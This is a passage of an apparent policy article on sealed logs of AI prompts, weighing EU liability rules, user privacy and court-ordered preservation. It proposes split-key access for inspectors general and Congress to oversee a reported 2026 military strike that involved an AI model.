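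European law is stricter when evidence is missing. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. If a company withholds relevant evidence, a court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A developer without logs may then struggle to defend itself, which gives it a reason to insist on sealed records. The directive covers injuries and property damage, but does not list an invasion of privacy on its own as a harm.

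### The privacy case

A developer that can read everything its customers send is a danger to them and to the people mentioned in their prompts. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. A developer could also use what it reads to compete with a customer, or an employee could sell the information. If Anthropic had been able to read the Pentagon's prompts in February, anyone who broke into Anthropic's systems might have learned what the US planned to bomb.

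Courts can also force a developer to keep and disclose the user data it holds. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers whose prompts it never stored.

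People who try to hold governments to account also need confidentiality. A reporter comparing satellite images of Minab, or an analyst deciding whether to report a cover-up, might not want to use a model whose supplier can read the conversation and also sells to the Pentagon. If a customer uploads illegally recorded calls, each additional company that stores them further exposes the people on the recordings.

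These are good reasons to keep prompts away from a developer's staff, but they don't justify a system that leaves no record anyone can ever open. Customers such as the reporter may be an exception, because their records would themselves be dangerous. For a police contractor or a military targeting system, sealed records protect most of the privacy at stake and preserve the evidence. The remaining difficulty is choosing who may open them.

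### Courts, inspectors general and auditors

Outside oversight of Minab has made little progress. More than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the strikes. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April. Lawmakers said Central Command has held it since then, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

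In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the military had evidence about the strike almost immediately. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered a new demand for the report that month. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel budget until he released it, according to Amnesty International USA. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said that the department would wait until after the midterm elections. The department had still not published the findings by November 26, more than three weeks after the elections.

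The investigators had access to the evidence because they worked for the organisation that held the records, but that organisation could keep their conclusions to itself. A substitute for the developer's oversight needs the power to publish its findings, or at least to report them to somebody who can act.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, provide some independent oversight. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records, and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. But the secretary can stop an investigation that touches on sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

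Courts are more independent, but they act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and the government can claim the evidence is secret. A private auditor can start sooner, but only with the access the customer agreed to in advance. Neither is likely to read classified prompts without the government's cooperation. Secrecy rules are milder for a bank or a software company, so a court order and an auditor with part of the key could uncover much of what a developer would have learned by reading the prompts itself.

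A government contract could split the key to the sealed records among the department, its inspector general and a cleared official who works for Congress, so that any two could open a record without the third. The developer would never see a target list, but someone would still have to examine the records. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

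Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and will be able to subpoena the department. It is unclear whether Claude's prompts from February still exist.
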